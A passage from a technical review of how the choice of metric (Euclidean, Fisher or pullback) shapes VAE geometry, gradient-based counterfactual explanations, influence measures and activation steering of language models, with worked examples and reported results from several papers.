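compared with $\delta\mu^2 + \delta\sigma^2$ under the averaged Euclidean metric. The pixel's unit cancels. Even a nonlinear re-encoding such as gamma encoding makes no difference, provided that we convert the distributions along with the pixel values, because the KL divergence stays the same. For yes-or-no data, Euclidean distance treats a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 like one from 0.50 to 0.51, while the Fisher metric makes the first about four times as long.

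The Fisher metric still depends on the choice of distribution family, as Arvanitidis and colleagues acknowledge. If $\sigma$ is the same constant for every pixel, the metric is the Euclidean one divided by $\sigma^2$, so the shortest paths are the same. The 2017 paper informally surveyed public VAE code and found that a constant standard deviation of one was common.

The researchers compared the Fisher and Euclidean metrics on four VAEs trained on images of the digit 1, and judged them comparable from plots of the latent space and its shortest paths. Making the decoder uncertain away from the data mattered more than the choice of metric. The Fisher metric's main advantage is that it works for other kinds of data. In a model of a walking person, where the data are the directions of the limbs, the shortest path produced plausible movements, while a straight line in latent space produced implausible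 ones.

*Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) extends the approach to diffusion models and contrasts it with the Euclidean feature metric of Park and colleagues. It reconstructs a Fisher metric on two-dimensional sections of the latent space and finds regions with boundaries where the metric changes abruptly. It calls these regions phases. At the boundaries it reports a divergent Lipschitz constant, meaning the ratio of output change to latent change grows without limit. A true divergence would remain under any smooth change of latent coordinates with an invertible Jacobian. But if the ratio is only very large, coordinates that stretch the region around the boundary could make the transition look gradual.

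## Steepest ascent in pixel and latent coordinates

A counterfactual is an image altered so that a classifier changes its decision. The obvious way to make one is to follow the gradient of the target class's score. Following it in pixel coordinates tends to add invisible noise, while following it in a generator's latent coordinates tends to change the picture's content, such as a person's hair colour. The results differ, even with the same classifier, because each method follows the direction of steepest ascent under a different metric.

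### One gradient, many steepest directions

Gradient ascent adds a multiple $\eta$ of the gradient to the current input. By the rule for gradients, the step in the coordinates $u = Ax$ is $\delta u = \eta A^{-\top}\nabla f$. Converting this displacement back to the old coordinates gives

$$\delta x = A^{-1}\delta u = \eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\nabla f = \eta\,(A^\top A)^{-1}\nabla f.$$

Suppose a merchant uses gradient ascent to raise the predicted price of a plank by one euro. The predicted price rises by 3 euros per metre and 0.2 euros per kilogram. With length in metres, the gradient step lengthens the plank by 33 centimetres and adds 22 grams. With length in centimetres, the gradient step for the same one-euro rise lengthens the plank by 7 millimetres and adds 4.9 kilograms.

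The direction of steepest ascent under a metric $G$ is $G^{-1}\nabla f$, so ordinary gradient ascent in $u$ amounts to choosing $G = A^\top A$ in $x$. Without a metric there is no steepest direction, only uphill and downhill ones. In fact, every uphill direction is the steepest under some metric. If $\nabla f^\top v > 0$, we can choose

$$G^{-1} = \frac{vv^\top}{\nabla f^\top v} + I - \frac{\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top}{\|\nabla f\|_2^2},$$

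which has only positive eigenvalues and turns $\nabla f$ into $v$. The predicted effect of a given step, $\nabla f^\top\delta x$, involves no metric.

### Steps through a generator

Let $x = g(z)$ be a generator with Jacobian $J$. By the chain rule, the score has the gradient $J^\top\nabla f$ with respect to $z$. A step $\delta z = \eta J^\top\nabla f$ therefore moves the image by

$$\delta x \approx J\,\delta z = \eta\,JJ^\top\nabla f = \eta\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,(u_i^\top\nabla f)\,u_i,$$

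where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $J$ and $u_i$ the left singular vectors. Latent ascent multiplies each component of the pixel gradient by the square of how far the generator moves the image in that direction per unit of latent length.

Suppose images vary in two perpendicular directions, with a standard deviation of 10 for content and 0.1 for noise. A linear generator produces them by multiplying two standard normal latent entries by 10 and 0.1. Let the classifier's gradient in pixel coordinates be $(1,\ 20)$, so its score is 20 times as sensitive to noise as to an equally large change in content. The table shows the steepest-ascent step in each coordinate system, scaled to raise the score by 1.

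| Step | Change in content | Change in noise | Length in pixels | Length in latent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ascent | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Latent ascent | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

In this example $JJ^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the data, so steepest ascent in latent coordinates uses the inverse covariance as its metric. The nonlinearity coefficient uses the same metric.

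*Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021) connects latent ascent with ascent along the data. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024), a longer study, derives the formula with $JJ^\top$ and explains why real classifiers resemble the example. Training uses only realistic images, so it hardly constrains a classifier's gradient in directions that lead away from them.

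Dombrowski and colleagues use a *normalizing flow* as the generator. This is an invertible network whose latent code has as many entries as the image, trained so that normally distributed codes give images distributed like the data. If the data fill only a thin layer around a curved surface, the flow must strongly compress the normal distribution in the directions that leave the surface, so the corresponding singular values of its Jacobian $J$ are small. They prove that for a well-trained flow, the factors by which $JJ^\top$ scales these directions go to zero as the layer's thickness does. They prove a similar result for GANs and autoencoders, under the stronger assumption that the generator can produce all of the data.

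### Counterfactuals from normalizing flows

One test used data on a known helix in three-dimensional space and a classifier that separated the helix's upper half from its lower half. Over 1,000 successful runs, ascent in the original coordinates ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, compared with 0.01 for ascent in latent coordinates.

Dombrowski and colleagues then used four image datasets. They turned handwritten fours into nines, non-blond people into blond people (CelebA), and healthy chest X-rays into ones showing an enlarged heart (CheXpert). They also raised or lowered a network's count of pedestrians in a shopping mall. For the classifiers, they followed the gradient until confidence in the target class passed 99%. Latent ascent closed the gap at the top of the four without changing its stroke width, and it changed the faces mainly in the hair. The table shows average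 Euclidean distances from the original images, as reported in their 2022 preprint.

| Task | Pixel distance, pixel ascent | Pixel distance, latent ascent | Latent distance, pixel ascent | Latent distance, latent ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four to nine | 2.54 | 4.82 | 41.9 | 35.3 |
| Not blond to blond | 2.84 | 19.10 | 473.7 | 138.4 |
| Healthy to enlarged heart | 1.59 | 13.69 | 355.5 | 64.9 |
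| Fewer pedestrians | 1.34 | 10.98 | 160.5 | 78.6 |
| More pedestrians | 1.33 | 15.90 | 142.5 | 116.9 |

In every row, pixel ascent makes the smaller change in pixels and latent ascent makes the smaller change in latent space. The two-direction example shows the same reversal. It is unavoidable when the score and generator are linear, because each method takes the shortest step under its own metric. The reversal alone is therefore weak evidence that pixel ascent leaves the data. The size of the latent distances is more informative. For CelebA, pixel ascent ended 474 latent units from the original image, while the average latent counterfactual was 380 units from the non-blond images in general.

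Dombrowski and colleagues also tested the results on separately trained classifiers of a simpler type, which assigned the latent counterfactuals to the target class much more often than the images from pixel ascent. As another measure, they divided the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by that of one trained on the original class. This ratio is lower when the image looks more like the target class. For the faces, the ratio was 1.16 for the originals, 1.14 after pixel ascent and 0.81 after latent ascent.

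REVISE, which combines latent ascent with a penalty on pixel distance, falls between the two methods. A stronger penalty kept the images closer to the originals, but the independent classifier assigned fewer of them to the target class.

The derivation does not describe these experiments exactly, because they used the optimizer Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. On the first step, this replaces $JJ^\top$ with $JDJ^\top$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The factor $J$ on the left still shrinks movement in directions with small singular values, but the direction of the step now also depends on the choice of latent axes.

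### Transforming the metric as well

The step $JJ^\top\nabla f$ depends on the latent coordinates even without Adam. The twisted re-encoding in the previous section leaves the distribution of generated images unchanged, but changes two singular values of $J$ from 1 and 1 to 8.5 and 0.12. Latent ascent then weights one image direction about 5,000 times as heavily as another, when it previously weighted them equally. Two equally good flows can therefore give different counterfactuals for the same classifier and photograph.

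Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, remove this dependence by using the decoder's pullback metric. Their method, RSGD, multiplies the latent gradient by the inverse of $J^\top J$ plus a term for the decoder's uncertainty. Without the uncertainty term, the image moves along

$$J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top\nabla f,$$

which is the pixel gradient projected onto the directions that the decoder can produce. As Pegios and colleagues note, another latent representation of the same distribution gives the same path. This is exact only for very small steps.

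In a flow, $J$ is square and invertible, so $J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top = I$, and the method would take exactly the pixel step that produces noise. Moving to latent coordinates does not change the step's direction if we transform the pixel metric along with them. Flow-based counterfactuals contain less noise because length is measured in the latent space, a choice Pegios and colleagues criticize. To avoid noise, RSGD relies on the uncertainty term and on a decoder with too few latent dimensions to produce most kinds of noise.

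The uncertainty term helps where the data have a gap. Pegios and colleagues built a wavy sheet of points with a hole in the middle. Their flow represented the hole poorly, and its paths ran through it, while RSGD's paths went around because the decoder's uncertainty increased the measured length of any path through the hole.

They also tested RSGD on two tables of personal data, with features scaled to the range 0 to 1. The Adult dataset has 13 features and records whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Give Me Some Credit has 10 features and concerns financial distress. Both methods searched the five-dimensional latent space of the same VAE. The distances are averages over the attempts that changed the predicted class.

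| Dataset and method | Steps | Distance to nearest training example | Distance from original | Confidence | Class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary latent ascent | 50 | 0.20 | 2.22 | 0.93 | 99% |
| Adult, RSGD | 50 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 70% |
| Adult, RSGD | 150 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 97% |
| Credit, ordinary latent ascent | 50 | 0.024 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Credit, RSGD | 50 | 0.019 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 89% |
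| Credit, RSGD | 150 | 0.024 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 93% |

After the same number of steps, RSGD stays closer to the data but changes fewer decisions. On Adult, it is still four times closer to the training data when it takes enough steps to reach a similar confidence. On the credit data, RSGD ends up equally far from the training data after three times as many steps and still reaches lower confidence, so the pullback metric has no clear benefit there.

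### Metrics from robust features

Zaher and colleagues also tested VSGD, their name for Dombrowski and colleagues' method without Adam, on the animal photographs from the previous section, with StyleGAN2 as the generator. The table compares it with the other four methods. Of these, RSGD-C uses an ordinary classifier's features and PCG uses robust features. The *semantic margin* is positive if the result lies in a region of robust feature space occupied by real images of the target class. The alignment scores measure how well the direction of change fits the geometry each metric defines.

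| Method | Class changed | Semantic margin | Alignment, pixels | Alignment, ordinary features | Alignment, robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | −0.48 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| VSGD | 92% | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| RSGD | 96% | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| PCG | 95% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

All five methods almost always change the classifier's decision, so we can't tell from a changed decision whether the animal in the picture has changed. Each of the three methods with a pullback metric aligns best with the metric it uses.

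The negative margin for VSGD conflicts with the more favourable results from flows. Zaher and colleagues argue that a generator as versatile as StyleGAN can produce adversarial images, which look realistic but fool the classifier. A latent step can then reach such an image without leaving the generator's range.

PCG's high margin is harder to attribute to its metric. Steepest ascent favours directions that are short under the metric. A robust network's features hardly respond to adversarial noise, so such noise is short under their pullback metric. Plain steepest ascent under this metric would therefore favour any adversarial noise that the generator can produce.

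PCG avoids this by starting from a real image of the target class, a choice Zaher and colleagues call critical. It finds a short path from the original image to that one, then pulls the endpoint back towards the original while keeping the target label. Measuring the metric's contribution would require running the same procedure from the same images with pixel distance instead.

### The classifier or the generator

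A counterfactual that turns brown hair blond may show that the classifier uses hair colour, or only that the generator can draw blond hair and that this change happens to raise the score.

Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate the first reading with a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square. A classifier trained on it might use size instead of shape, and they expect counterfactuals to expose this by showing larger squares and smaller circles. But a generator trained on the same data has no examples of large squares, so if its latent steps stay close to the data, they must change size and shape together.

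A linear version makes the problem precise. Let size and roundness each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For a classifier that uses only size, the gradient is $(1,\ 0)$, and latent ascent multiplies it by the covariance matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a classifier that uses only roundness, the step is $(0.9,\ 1)$. The two classifiers use different features and their gradients are perpendicular, but their counterfactuals point in directions only 6° apart. The generator can also hide a feature that the classifier uses, because multiplying by $J^\top$ removes from the gradient any pattern that the generator cannot produce.

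Most of the evidence above, including agreement from a second classifier, a low reconstruction error and a positive semantic margin, shows that the changed image looks convincingly like the target class, such as a blond person or a dog. It doesn't show which changes affected the first classifier's output. PCG starts from an image of a real dog, so its result may keep dog features that have no effect on that output.

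These tests can even penalize a correct explanation. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* states the usual requirement that a visual counterfactual make a meaningful change, not an imperceptible one. But if a classifier responds to imperceptible noise, the images from pixel ascent correctly show this, even if a second classifier ignores the noise.

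It would help to separate the two readings if we trained several classifiers to rely on different known features and explained them all with one generator. If the size classifier and the roundness classifier get nearly the same counterfactual, the generator determines most of what the counterfactual shows. We could also keep the classifier and retrain the generator on data that include large squares and small circles. In the linear example, this would remove the correlation, and the step for the size classifier would become $(1,\ 0)$.

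The most direct test is to edit the features separately. The latent step for the size classifier changes size by 1 and roundness by 0.9, but changing roundness alone doesn't change the score. For a photograph, one would recolour only the hair and run the classifier again. The effect of a specific edit doesn't depend on a metric, so this test gives the same answer whichever method suggested the edit.

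## Relabelled activations and metrics taken from the output distribution

Researchers who study language models compare hidden activations by cosine similarity, search for nearest neighbours among them, and *steer* a model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Cosines, distances and unit lengths all require a metric. Euclidean length is harder to justify for activations than for pixels, because an activation's units depend only on how the network happens to represent its internal values. One proposed remedy is to measure a change in activations by how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities.

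### Multiplying a hidden layer by a matrix

The compensation from the first section also works for the activations $h$ of a hidden layer. If we multiply them by an invertible matrix $A$ and replace the next layer's weights $W$ by $WA^{-1}$, every output stays the same, because

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) + b = Wh + b.$$

The table shows the effect of multiplying the first of two activations by ten, so that $A$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. The last two rows are for an output whose gradient is $(1, 1)$ in the original coordinates.

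| Quantity | Original | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 0.98 |
| Distance from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$ | 2 | 20 |
| Euclidean length of the gradient | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Step along the gradient, in original coordinates | $(1, 1)$ | $(0.01, 1)$ |

After the relabelling, two activations that were perpendicular are nearly parallel, and two neighbours that were equally distant are at very different distances. Steering along the gradient used to change both activations equally, but now it changes almost only the second.

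Some kinds of steering do not have this problem. A common method subtracts the mean activation over prompts without some property from the mean over prompts with it. This difference is a displacement, so relabelling multiplies it by $A$, and adding it to an activation has the same effect in both coordinate systems. Rescaling it to unit length first makes the strength of the intervention, but not its direction, depend on the coordinates.

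### Pulling back the Fisher metric

A language model computes a final hidden state $h_L$ and multiplies it by an *unembedding matrix*, which has one row $w_a$ for each token $a$ in the vocabulary. The softmax turns the resulting logits into the probabilities $p_a$ of the next token. In terms of $h_L$, the Fisher metric is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current prediction:

$$H = \sum_a p_a\,(w_a - \bar w)(w_a - \bar w)^\top, \qquad \bar w = \sum_a p_a w_a.$$

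If $J$ is the Jacobian of $h_L$ with respect to the activations $h$ of an earlier layer, the pullback metric at that layer is

$$G = J^\top H J.$$

As with the image decoders discussed earlier, half of the squared length $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ approximates the KL divergence that a small displacement $\delta$ causes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove this by writing $\log p_a = w_a^\top h_L - \Lambda(h_L)$, where $\Lambda$ is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The KL divergence caused by a change $\Delta$ in the final state is then

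$$\Lambda(h_L + \Delta) - \Lambda(h_L) - \nabla\Lambda(h_L)^\top\Delta.$$

The subtraction removes the first-order part of $\Lambda$ and leaves about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, because $H$ is the Hessian of $\Lambda$. Substituting $\Delta \approx J\delta$ gives the result.

For example, suppose a model has two tokens, both with probability ½, and the difference between their logits is $h_1 + h_2$. Then

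$$G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $h_1$ by 0.2 should cause a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot0.2^2 = 0.005$, and the exact value is 0.00499.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) checks the approximation on 11 real models. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted divergence, with a median ratio of 1.000.

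### Chentsov's theorem

Every pullback metric gives lengths that don't depend on the activation coordinates, so this property isn't a reason to choose the Fisher metric over the others. Chentsov's theorem, which Picozzi cites, supports that choice by showing that the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only metric on probability distributions that is invariant under every change of description that preserves statistical information.

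Suppose a distribution over two outcomes changes from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$. If we toss a fair coin whenever the first outcome occurs, and record heads and tails as separate outcomes, the distribution changes from $(0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$ to $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$. The coin adds no information about the original distribution, but the Euclidean length of the change falls from 0.141 to 0.122. The squared Fisher length at the starting point, the sum of $\delta p_a^2/p_a$, is 0.04 in both cases.

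The theorem does not determine which outcomes to consider. We could use the next token, the whole continuation, or only the seven weekdays in a question about dates, and each choice gives a different $G$. The choice matters because a displacement with no effect on the next token may still change the tokens after it, since earlier activations in a transformer can affect later positions through attention.

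### Directions of zero length

In the two-token example, the displacement $(1, -1)$ has length zero because it doesn't change the prediction. Zero-length directions make $G$ singular, which complicates finding the best way to steer. Suppose we want to raise some score by $\rho$, and let $q$ be the gradient of that score with respect to the activations. The shortest step minimizes $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\,\delta$ subject to $q^\top\delta = \rho$. If $G$ is invertible, the solution is a multiple of $G^{-1}q$, the direction of steepest ascent under $G$.

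If $G$ isn't invertible, there may be many solutions. In the example, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ all raise the logit difference by 1 and have the same length under $G$. Wang and colleagues select the step with the smallest Euclidean length, here $(0.5, 0.5)$. If we rescale the first activation to be ten times larger, the same rule gives a step that equals $(0.01, 0.99)$ in the original coordinates. The two steps differ only by a displacement with zero length under $G$, but that displacement may affect later tokens.

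Metrics computed from real networks also assign almost zero length to many directions. In GPT-2 Small, a language model with 768 activations per position, Wang and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of $G$ was typically 50 to 95 million times the smallest, so inverting $G$ directly is unreliable.

### Damping with the identity

The usual remedy is *damping*, which replaces $G^{-1}q$ with $(G + \alpha I)^{-1}q$ for a small positive $\alpha$. The identity matrix is the Euclidean metric in the current coordinates, so damping brings back the dependence on coordinates that the Fisher metric had removed.

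Let $G$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, let $q = (1, 1)$, and set $\alpha$ to 0.01 times the largest eigenvalue, a typical choice in Picozzi's experiments. The table gives the steering direction before and after we multiply the second activation by ten, with the later direction converted back to the original coordinates.

| Method | Original | Second activation ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
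| No damping | $(1, 100)$ | $(1, 100)$ |
| Damping with the identity | $(1, 50.5)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Damping with a transformed metric | $(1, 50.5)$ | $(1, 50.5)$ |

In the relabelled network, damping with the identity gives the direction $(1, 1)$, which is the ordinary gradient in the original coordinates, so the Fisher metric has no effect. The last row replaces $I$ with a reference metric $R$ that equals the identity in the original coordinates and transforms under the relabelling by the usual rule for metrics. This makes the directions agree, but it requires choosing $R$.

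Picozzi tested this on the language model Pythia-410M, using 12 prompts and relabellings that stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. Transforming $R$ reproduced the original steering direction to within a relative error of $10^{-12}$. Using a fresh identity matrix instead gave a median error of 1.23 and a minimum of 0.54. Picozzi's steering experiments nevertheless use the identity in each model's native coordinates, which are defined by its published weights.

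Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ in proportion to the median eigenvalue of $G$ and prove that the solution then transforms correctly when all activations change by the same factor. Rescaling a single activation can still change the direction, as in the table, so their description of the solution as independent of the activations' units is true only if all activations share one unit.

### An invariant measure of influence

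Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, had earlier used the Fisher metric to compare a classifier's sensitivity to changes with different scales, such as changes to pixels and to weights. For a function $f$, such as the loss, their *influence measure* is the largest squared change in $f$ relative to the squared Fisher length of the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{FI} = \max_\delta\frac{(\nabla f^\top\delta)^2}{\delta^\top G\,\delta}.$$

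A smooth relabelling with an invertible Jacobian leaves the numerator and denominator unchanged for corresponding displacements, so the maximum is invariant. Shu and Zhu contrast this invariance with the Jacobian norm of Novak and colleagues. When there are more inputs than classes, $G$ is singular, so Shu and Zhu compute the measure as $\nabla f^\top G^\dagger\nabla f$. The pseudoinverse $G^\dagger$ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of $G$ and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero.

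This formula gives the maximum only if $f$ doesn't change, to first order, along any zero-length direction. Otherwise the ratio is unbounded, while the formula returns a finite number that depends on the coordinates. For example, if $G$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0, and $\nabla f = (1, 1)$, the formula gives 1. If we replace the second coordinate with $u_2 = x_2 + 3x_1$, $G$ stays the same but the gradient becomes $(-2, 1)$, and the formula gives 4. The result changes because the pseudoinverse restricts the maximum to displacements perpendicular to the zero-length directions, and which displacements are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. Their invariance theorem therefore needs an additional condition on $f$.

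Their experiments meet this condition. In all of them, $f$ is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ of one label, so a displacement that leaves the class probabilities unchanged also leaves $f$ unchanged. But the measure then has another weakness. Suppose the perturbation can change the class probabilities in any combination that keeps their sum at 1, as we would expect with ten classes and thousands of pixels. For a change $\delta p$ in the label's probability, the smallest possible squared Fisher length is $\delta p^2/(p(1-p))$, which we get by spreading the opposite change over the other classes in proportion to their probabilities. The change in $f$ is $-\delta p/p$, and so

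$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{\delta p^2}{p^2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{\delta p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The score depends only on the probability of the label, so two networks that assign the label the same probability get the same score, even if one network's probabilities change a thousand times faster with the pixels.

The published results fit this formula. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 test images, the 75th percentile of the measure was 0.031 and the maximum was 3.579, which correspond to confidences of 97% and 22% in the predicted class. Shu and Zhu found similar patterns whether they perturbed the pixels or all the weights, as expected if both measures equal $(1-p)/p$. They found more outliers among MNIST training images with this measure than with the Jacobian norm at comparable precision. However, when $p$ is the probability of the true label, the formula ranks images in the same order as the ordinary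 loss.

The measure can vary between pixels, because a single pixel cannot change ten probabilities independently. But it shows only how a pixel's effect is distributed among the classes, since multiplying all of the pixel's derivatives by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. In two examples, changing the highest-scoring pixel altered the predicted class. Measuring how easily an attacker can change a prediction also requires a metric on the inputs, such as the limit on the change per pixel in the section on Lipschitz constants.

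### Steering language models with FishBack

Wang and colleagues applied the pullback Fisher metric to three grammatical changes, from "run" to "runs", "running" and the past tense. They steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B until the target form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the combined probability of the original and target forms, and then measured the KL divergence over all other tokens. A method is better if it changes the distribution over these other tokens less for the same grammatical change.

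They compared FishBack with five existing methods and with their own procedure with $G$ replaced by the identity. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's disturbance to FishBack's, so values above 1 are better for FishBack. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
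| Same procedure with the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The second row best isolates the effect of the metric. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, FishBack's advantage over the identity was no longer significant. Each comparison includes only the cases where both methods reached the target. The larger models needed an approximation that keeps about 1,000 tokens and 50 directions and does not update the Jacobian between steps. The score is close to the quantity that FishBack minimizes, so the results show that a local approximation remains useful for steps of practical size, but not that the steered text is better.

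Wang and colleagues attribute the unreliability of existing steering methods to an assumption that activation space is Euclidean. This explanation doesn't fit CAA well, because CAA's direction is a difference of means and needs no metric. As evidence against the assumption, they report that at every layer tested in GPT-2 Small, $G$ differs from the closest multiple of the identity by more than 97% in relative Frobenius norm. But this percentage also depends on the coordinates, because it measures $G$ against Euclidean length in the native ones. If $G$ is invertible, relabelling the activations with $A = G^{1/2}$ turns $G$ into the identity, and the difference falls to zero. No single relabelling would do this for every prompt, because $G$ changes with the activations.

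Picozzi reports much larger gains across 16 models, with Fisher steering changing the output 11 to 127 times less than Euclidean steering for the same effect on the target score. These ratios are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because Picozzi sums the KL divergence over all tokens and all steps, whereas Wang and colleagues leave out the target forms and compare only the start with the end. Relabelling the activations would change both sets of ratios, because Euclidean steering would then take a different direction.

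Since $G$ depends on the prompt, a steering vector that works well for one prompt may disturb the predictions on another. Picozzi therefore averaged $G$ over four reference prompts and used the average to compute one vector for many prompts. In four models, this vector changed the predictions on the reference texts 3 to 6 times less than a Euclidean vector with the same effect on the prompts used to compute it. A linear relabelling transforms every $G$ in the average by the same rule, so the average also transforms as a metric.

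### Learned metrics

$J$ takes a lot of compute to calculate in a large model, so *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to approximate the metric. This encoder maps activations from Llama-3.1-8B to a smaller space in which Euclidean distance should match the Hellinger distance between the model's output distributions. For small changes, the squared Hellinger distance is one eighth of the squared Fisher length, so the encoder's pullback metric approximates $G$ up to a constant factor. Steering then follows the shortest path between two activations under this metric instead of a straight line.

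They tested it on four arithmetic tasks, whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. At the end of the path, the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as with the better of two baselines. The outputs along the path also stayed closer to the model's usual ones for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. The method doesn't need a label for each prompt, but someone must choose the set of answers.

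The encoder's metric assigns zero length to many directions, so Oozeer and colleagues add $\epsilon I$ to it. They call this addition "a structural part of the metric we actually use", and a count of dimensions supports that description. The layer has 4,096 activations, but probabilities for seven weekdays and an "other" category can vary in only seven independent ways. With an exact output metric, $\epsilon I$ would therefore be the only source of length in at least 4,089 dimensions, and the lengths it assigns there depend on the native coordinates.

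Other work obtains a metric from the distribution of activations rather than the outputs. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, fitted variational autoencoders to activations and pulled Euclidean length in activation space back to the latent codes. They divided the length of the shortest path between two codes by the straight-line distance between them, and took ratios other than 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. However, the path length is in units of activation and the straight-line distance is in units of latent code. A linear decoder that multiplies one latent entry by ten and another by one gives ratios from 1 to 10, depending on the direction, so these ratios don't show that activation space is curved. Their steering method, which follows curved paths, did outperform a linear baseline on several behavioural traits.

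### Agreement between independently trained models

Picozzi also used output distributions to compare ten models of different designs, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model read the same 200 sentence openings and predicted the next token. For each pair of openings, Picozzi computed the Fisher–Rao distance between the two predictions, which is the length of the shortest path between them under the Fisher metric:

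$$d_{ij} = 2\arccos\sum_a\sqrt{p_i(a)\,p_j(a)}.$$

Two models agree if their distances put the pairs of openings in a similar order from near to far. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. When Picozzi repeated the comparison with cosine distances between middle-layer activations, the average was 0.62.

The calculation behind the 0.88 compares only final predictions and does not involve $J$, so it is not evidence for using $G$ on activations. We should also expect the models' predictions to agree better than their internal states, because all the models learned to predict text. The work is a single-author preprint. Its strongest result on coordinates can be shown without an experiment, because relabelling the activations cannot change the distances between predictions.

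When Picozzi relabelled each model's activations with its own random matrix, agreement between the models' cosine distances fell steadily as the matrices stretched the activations more unevenly. Training thus seems to produce coordinates that are more comparable between models than randomly stretched ones. If the native coordinates were as arbitrary as the algebra allows, we would have little reason to expect cosine distances in one model to resemble those in another. The result doesn't show that the native coordinates are the best possible, since uneven stretching can lower agreement just by giving a few random directions most of the weight.

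### Coordinates that the architecture singles out

A relabelling preserves the function but may not preserve the architecture. Each unit in a ReLU layer applies its nonlinearity separately, so if we mix the activations with a general invertible matrix $A$, the next layer can undo the mixing, but the mixed values are no longer the outputs of ReLU units. Only reordering the units and rescaling each by a positive factor keeps the layer in its original form. The axes of the individual units are therefore a *privileged basis*, meaning one that the network's design distinguishes from others.

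No such nonlinearity acts on the entries of a transformer's residual stream, but most layers normalize the stream before reading from it. A common form of normalization, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a trained gain. We can move the gains into the weight matrices that follow. Since a rotation doesn't change the root mean square, we can then rotate everything that writes to the stream and apply the inverse rotation to everything that reads from it. The result is an ordinary transformer with the same outputs. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this freedom to align the stream with its principal components and delete the smallest ones.

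The architecture cannot absorb a relabelling by a general matrix in the same way. The vectors $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$ both have a root mean square of about 1. If we multiply the first entry by ten, their root mean squares become about 10 and 1, so RMSNorm would divide the two vectors by different amounts. To compensate, we would have to add a step that undoes the relabelling before each normalization. The existing architecture can absorb only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, all of which preserve cosine similarity.

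RMSNorm also provides a candidate for the reference metric $R$ in damping, because it computes Euclidean length in the network's native coordinates. This gives us a reason to damp with the identity in those coordinates, provided that we transform the metric whenever we relabel the activations. But this length doesn't measure how much a displacement affects the output, since two perpendicular displacements of equal length can have very different effects.

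Training can also make individual axes meaningful. Adam, the most common family of optimizers for transformers, rescales the update of each weight separately, so rotating the axes changes the course of training. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found extreme activations concentrated along particular native axes and identified Adam as the likely cause. The native axes are a sensible choice for studying how a model was trained or how to store its activations with fewer bits. But the extreme values are not a property of the function the model computes, because a rotated copy of the finished model makes the same predictions without them.

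### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, instead choose an inner product by what the directions mean. Some concepts can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it is masculine or feminine. In a *causal inner product*, the directions for such concepts are perpendicular. For two unembedding vectors $v$ and $v'$, they use

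$$\langle v, v'\rangle = v^\top C^{-1}v',$$

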